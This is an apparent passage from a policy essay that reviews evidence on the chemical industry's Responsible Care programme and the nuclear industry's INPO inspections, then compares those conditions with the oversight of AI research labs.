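In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to have programmes for reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the industry association had never expelled one for failing. A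 member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox could test the programme because the EPA has collected reports on toxic emissions from American factories since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. The association's members in the sample grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. Since a pound of arsenic does more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol, King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals that require emergency action after smaller spills. One pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with the norm for plants of its size in its branch of the industry.

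Members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left, so that comparison rested on little data. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement and may have slowed it.

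The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990 and members did not, so King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

They attribute this to membership hiding poor performance. If outsiders can't tell a company that follows the codes from one that has only signed them, a poor performer can join and gain the better reputation without making the effort to comply. Han and colleagues' model of pledges predicts this behavior when nobody punishes broken pledges.

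The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Most companies in the association in 1990 had joined before the programme existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. More plausibly, existing members signed up to the programme because they had to and then did little. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

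### Pollution, accidents and reputation

Later studies dealt more carefully with the fact that companies choose whether to join. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had relied on poor data about how much plants produced, and that a company might join because it was finding pollution hard to reduce. They therefore looked at a company's other plants. A company under pressure over its plant in New Jersey may join the programme, which also enrols its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute more or less, so a change there probably comes from membership. The method would mislead if the company moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana.

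In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's (2013) *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods found one.

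The difference makes sense if companies looked after their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, whereas routine emissions do gradual harm, mostly to people outside the company. Ethics review has the same difficulty when it protects outsiders whose injuries cost the company nothing.

Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) measured how far an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in the industry. The loss was about 0.3% before Bhopal, about 1.1% after it, and negligible once Responsible Care existed. The programme shielded share prices across the industry from accidents at member companies, including those of competitors that had not joined. Barnett and King think members achieved this by talking more openly to the public,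 whether or not they had become any safer. A voluntary programme can therefore protect an industry's reputation without delivering the safety it promised the public.

### Outside certification

The association announced in 2002 that its members would have to be certified by independent auditors, and it launched the system in 2005. Unflattering research may have contributed to the change. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* quotes King as saying that a federal report credited a study by him and Lenox with a direct role in the programme's reform.

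The auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. But they certify its management systems, checking, for example, whether it sets environmental goals and tracks progress towards them. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that they do not require any particular level of emissions.

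Certification had no measurable effect on pollution. The final version of that study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how pollution changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

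These results don't prove that outside audits are useless, because auditors may have had little left to improve. By 2002 the law covered about 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, and it applied to non-members too. The results are still a reason for caution about audits that check procedures. The auditors under the White House accord will judge whether a company's controls operate as intended, and Responsible Care's auditors ask a similar question.

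### Inspectors from other nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joining is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, described how it worked in about 2010. The United States then had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were INPO's own inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. INPO pays industry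 salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. It is still a large organisation, with 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. About 10% to 15% of sites got a 3 or a 4, which would have been seven to ten of the 66. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

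A poor grade from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can embarrass a utility and also raise its insurance premiums, because the industry's insurer sees the grades and charges safer plants less. A utility that left INPO would risk losing its insurance. INPO also reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how these powers combine. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down years later. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

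### Whether the inspections made reactors safer

American reactors became much safer after 1979. The National Commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold improvement in a measure of radiation safety since the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

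It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so, unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its supervision after the accident. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), a study of unplanned shutdowns in this period, describes the safety drive as led by the NRC.

A near miss in Ohio is the best reason for doubt. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant delay an inspection, and INPO's reviews had not prevented the problem either. INPO later warned utilities in a confidential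 report that the cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be common in the industry. The public learned of the warning only because somebody leaked it to the *New York Times*, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

Managers may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but this secrecy leaves outsiders unable to check the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

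Competition did not obviously make reactors less safe. After some states opened their electricity markets, utilities whose prices had been regulated sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in such research and found a much smaller effect, with none in the years before 2008. Neither study found the decline that some policymakers had feared. Safety is unusually good for profit in this industry, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, and recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, by INPO's estimate. The new owners also faced the same inspectors, insurer and regulator as everyone else, so these results describe competition under rules that bind every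 competitor.

Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they have seen none of the savings and may regard INPO as more red tape. Their hesitation could also be sensible, since INPO designed its methods for much larger plants.

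Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chairman has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, so INPO's success is now being used to justify weakening the regulator that helped it succeed.

### How AI research compares

Five conditions differ between these fields and help to explain their results. The last column rates how well present AI research meets each one.

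| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Genome editing | Chemicals | Nuclear power | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few in 1974, many by 1980 | Many laboratories and clinics | About 1,500 companies | 26 utilities | Good at the frontier, poor elsewhere |
| Visibility of breaches | Low | Low unless someone talks | Emissions public, practices hidden | High to inspectors, low to the public | Poor |
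| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong among scientists | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Middling |
| Outside power to punish | Loss of grants, some local laws | Prison | Little within the programme | Regulator and insurer | Weak but growing |
| Cost of entry | Fairly low | Low | Moderate | Very high | Good at the frontier, poor elsewhere |

**Number of actors.** There are few enough frontier labs that their chief executives could all meet in one room, as those of the nuclear utilities do, and each would notice if another stayed away. But any business with a chatbot and some users could run the hypothetical persuasion study, so an agreement among the frontier labs would not cover most of the businesses that could run it.

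Outsiders can't tell when a company skips a review, and no agency collects figures on AI research as the EPA does on emissions. The evaluators METR has placed at Anthropic are the closest equivalent to INPO's visiting inspectors. Inspection by staff from rival labs would be harder to arrange. The National Commission foresaw this difficulty for oil companies, which didn't want competitors to see their technology, and AI labs guard their methods at least as closely.

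**Shared reputation.** After Three Mile Island, INPO's founding chairman said that each nuclear operator was a hostage of every other. AI companies are only partly in that position. When customers objected to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, they could switch to a rival's chatbot, so a scandal at one lab can benefit another. A disaster with many victims would probably hurt them all. Barnett and King's method, which tracks how one company's accident affects its rivals' share prices, could measure this for large publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta. If Meta's shares rise when Google has an accident, the two companies have little reason to police each other.

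Some recent laws fine a lab for breaking its own safety policy, but the fines are small for companies of this size. No American regulator can shut down a lab's research as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Insurance could add pressure, as it does for utilities, though an insurer would first need to know which labs are safer.

Training a frontier model costs far more than most newcomers can raise, as the long wait for a free equivalent of GPT-3 showed. But much other research is cheap, including most experiments on users and most retraining of models that others have released. New entrants can also disrupt an arrangement that has worked for decades, as the nuclear start-ups show.

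A body like INPO is therefore most plausible for the handful of labs that train frontier models. It would need access to their work and a regulator's backing, and it should probably be separate from the companies' lobbyists. The National Commission thought the American Petroleum Institute unfit to police oil drilling because it had long opposed safety rules. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists independence and an exclusive concern with safety among the reasons INPO works.

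### Why four cases prove little

Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and these fields provide examples of only four. Nuclear power also had nearly all the advantages at once, so its record can't show which of them mattered. The regulator may have had most of the effect and the meetings of chief executives very little, or the other way round.

The four cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. The National Commission mentions two voluntary programmes that are less often cited as models. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme, which the commission's chairman abandoned as "fundamentally flawed" during the financial crisis of 2008. Electric utilities persuaded the EPA to leave the storage of toxic coal ash to their own action plan, and in 2008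 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Other programmes have presumably lapsed without a disaster that would have led anyone to investigate them.

A good outcome does not always mean that restraint worked. Recombinant DNA proved much less dangerous than people had feared in 1974, so the 1970s might have passed without an accident even if every company had ignored the guidelines. Nobody yet knows whether the riskiest AI research will also prove less dangerous than feared.
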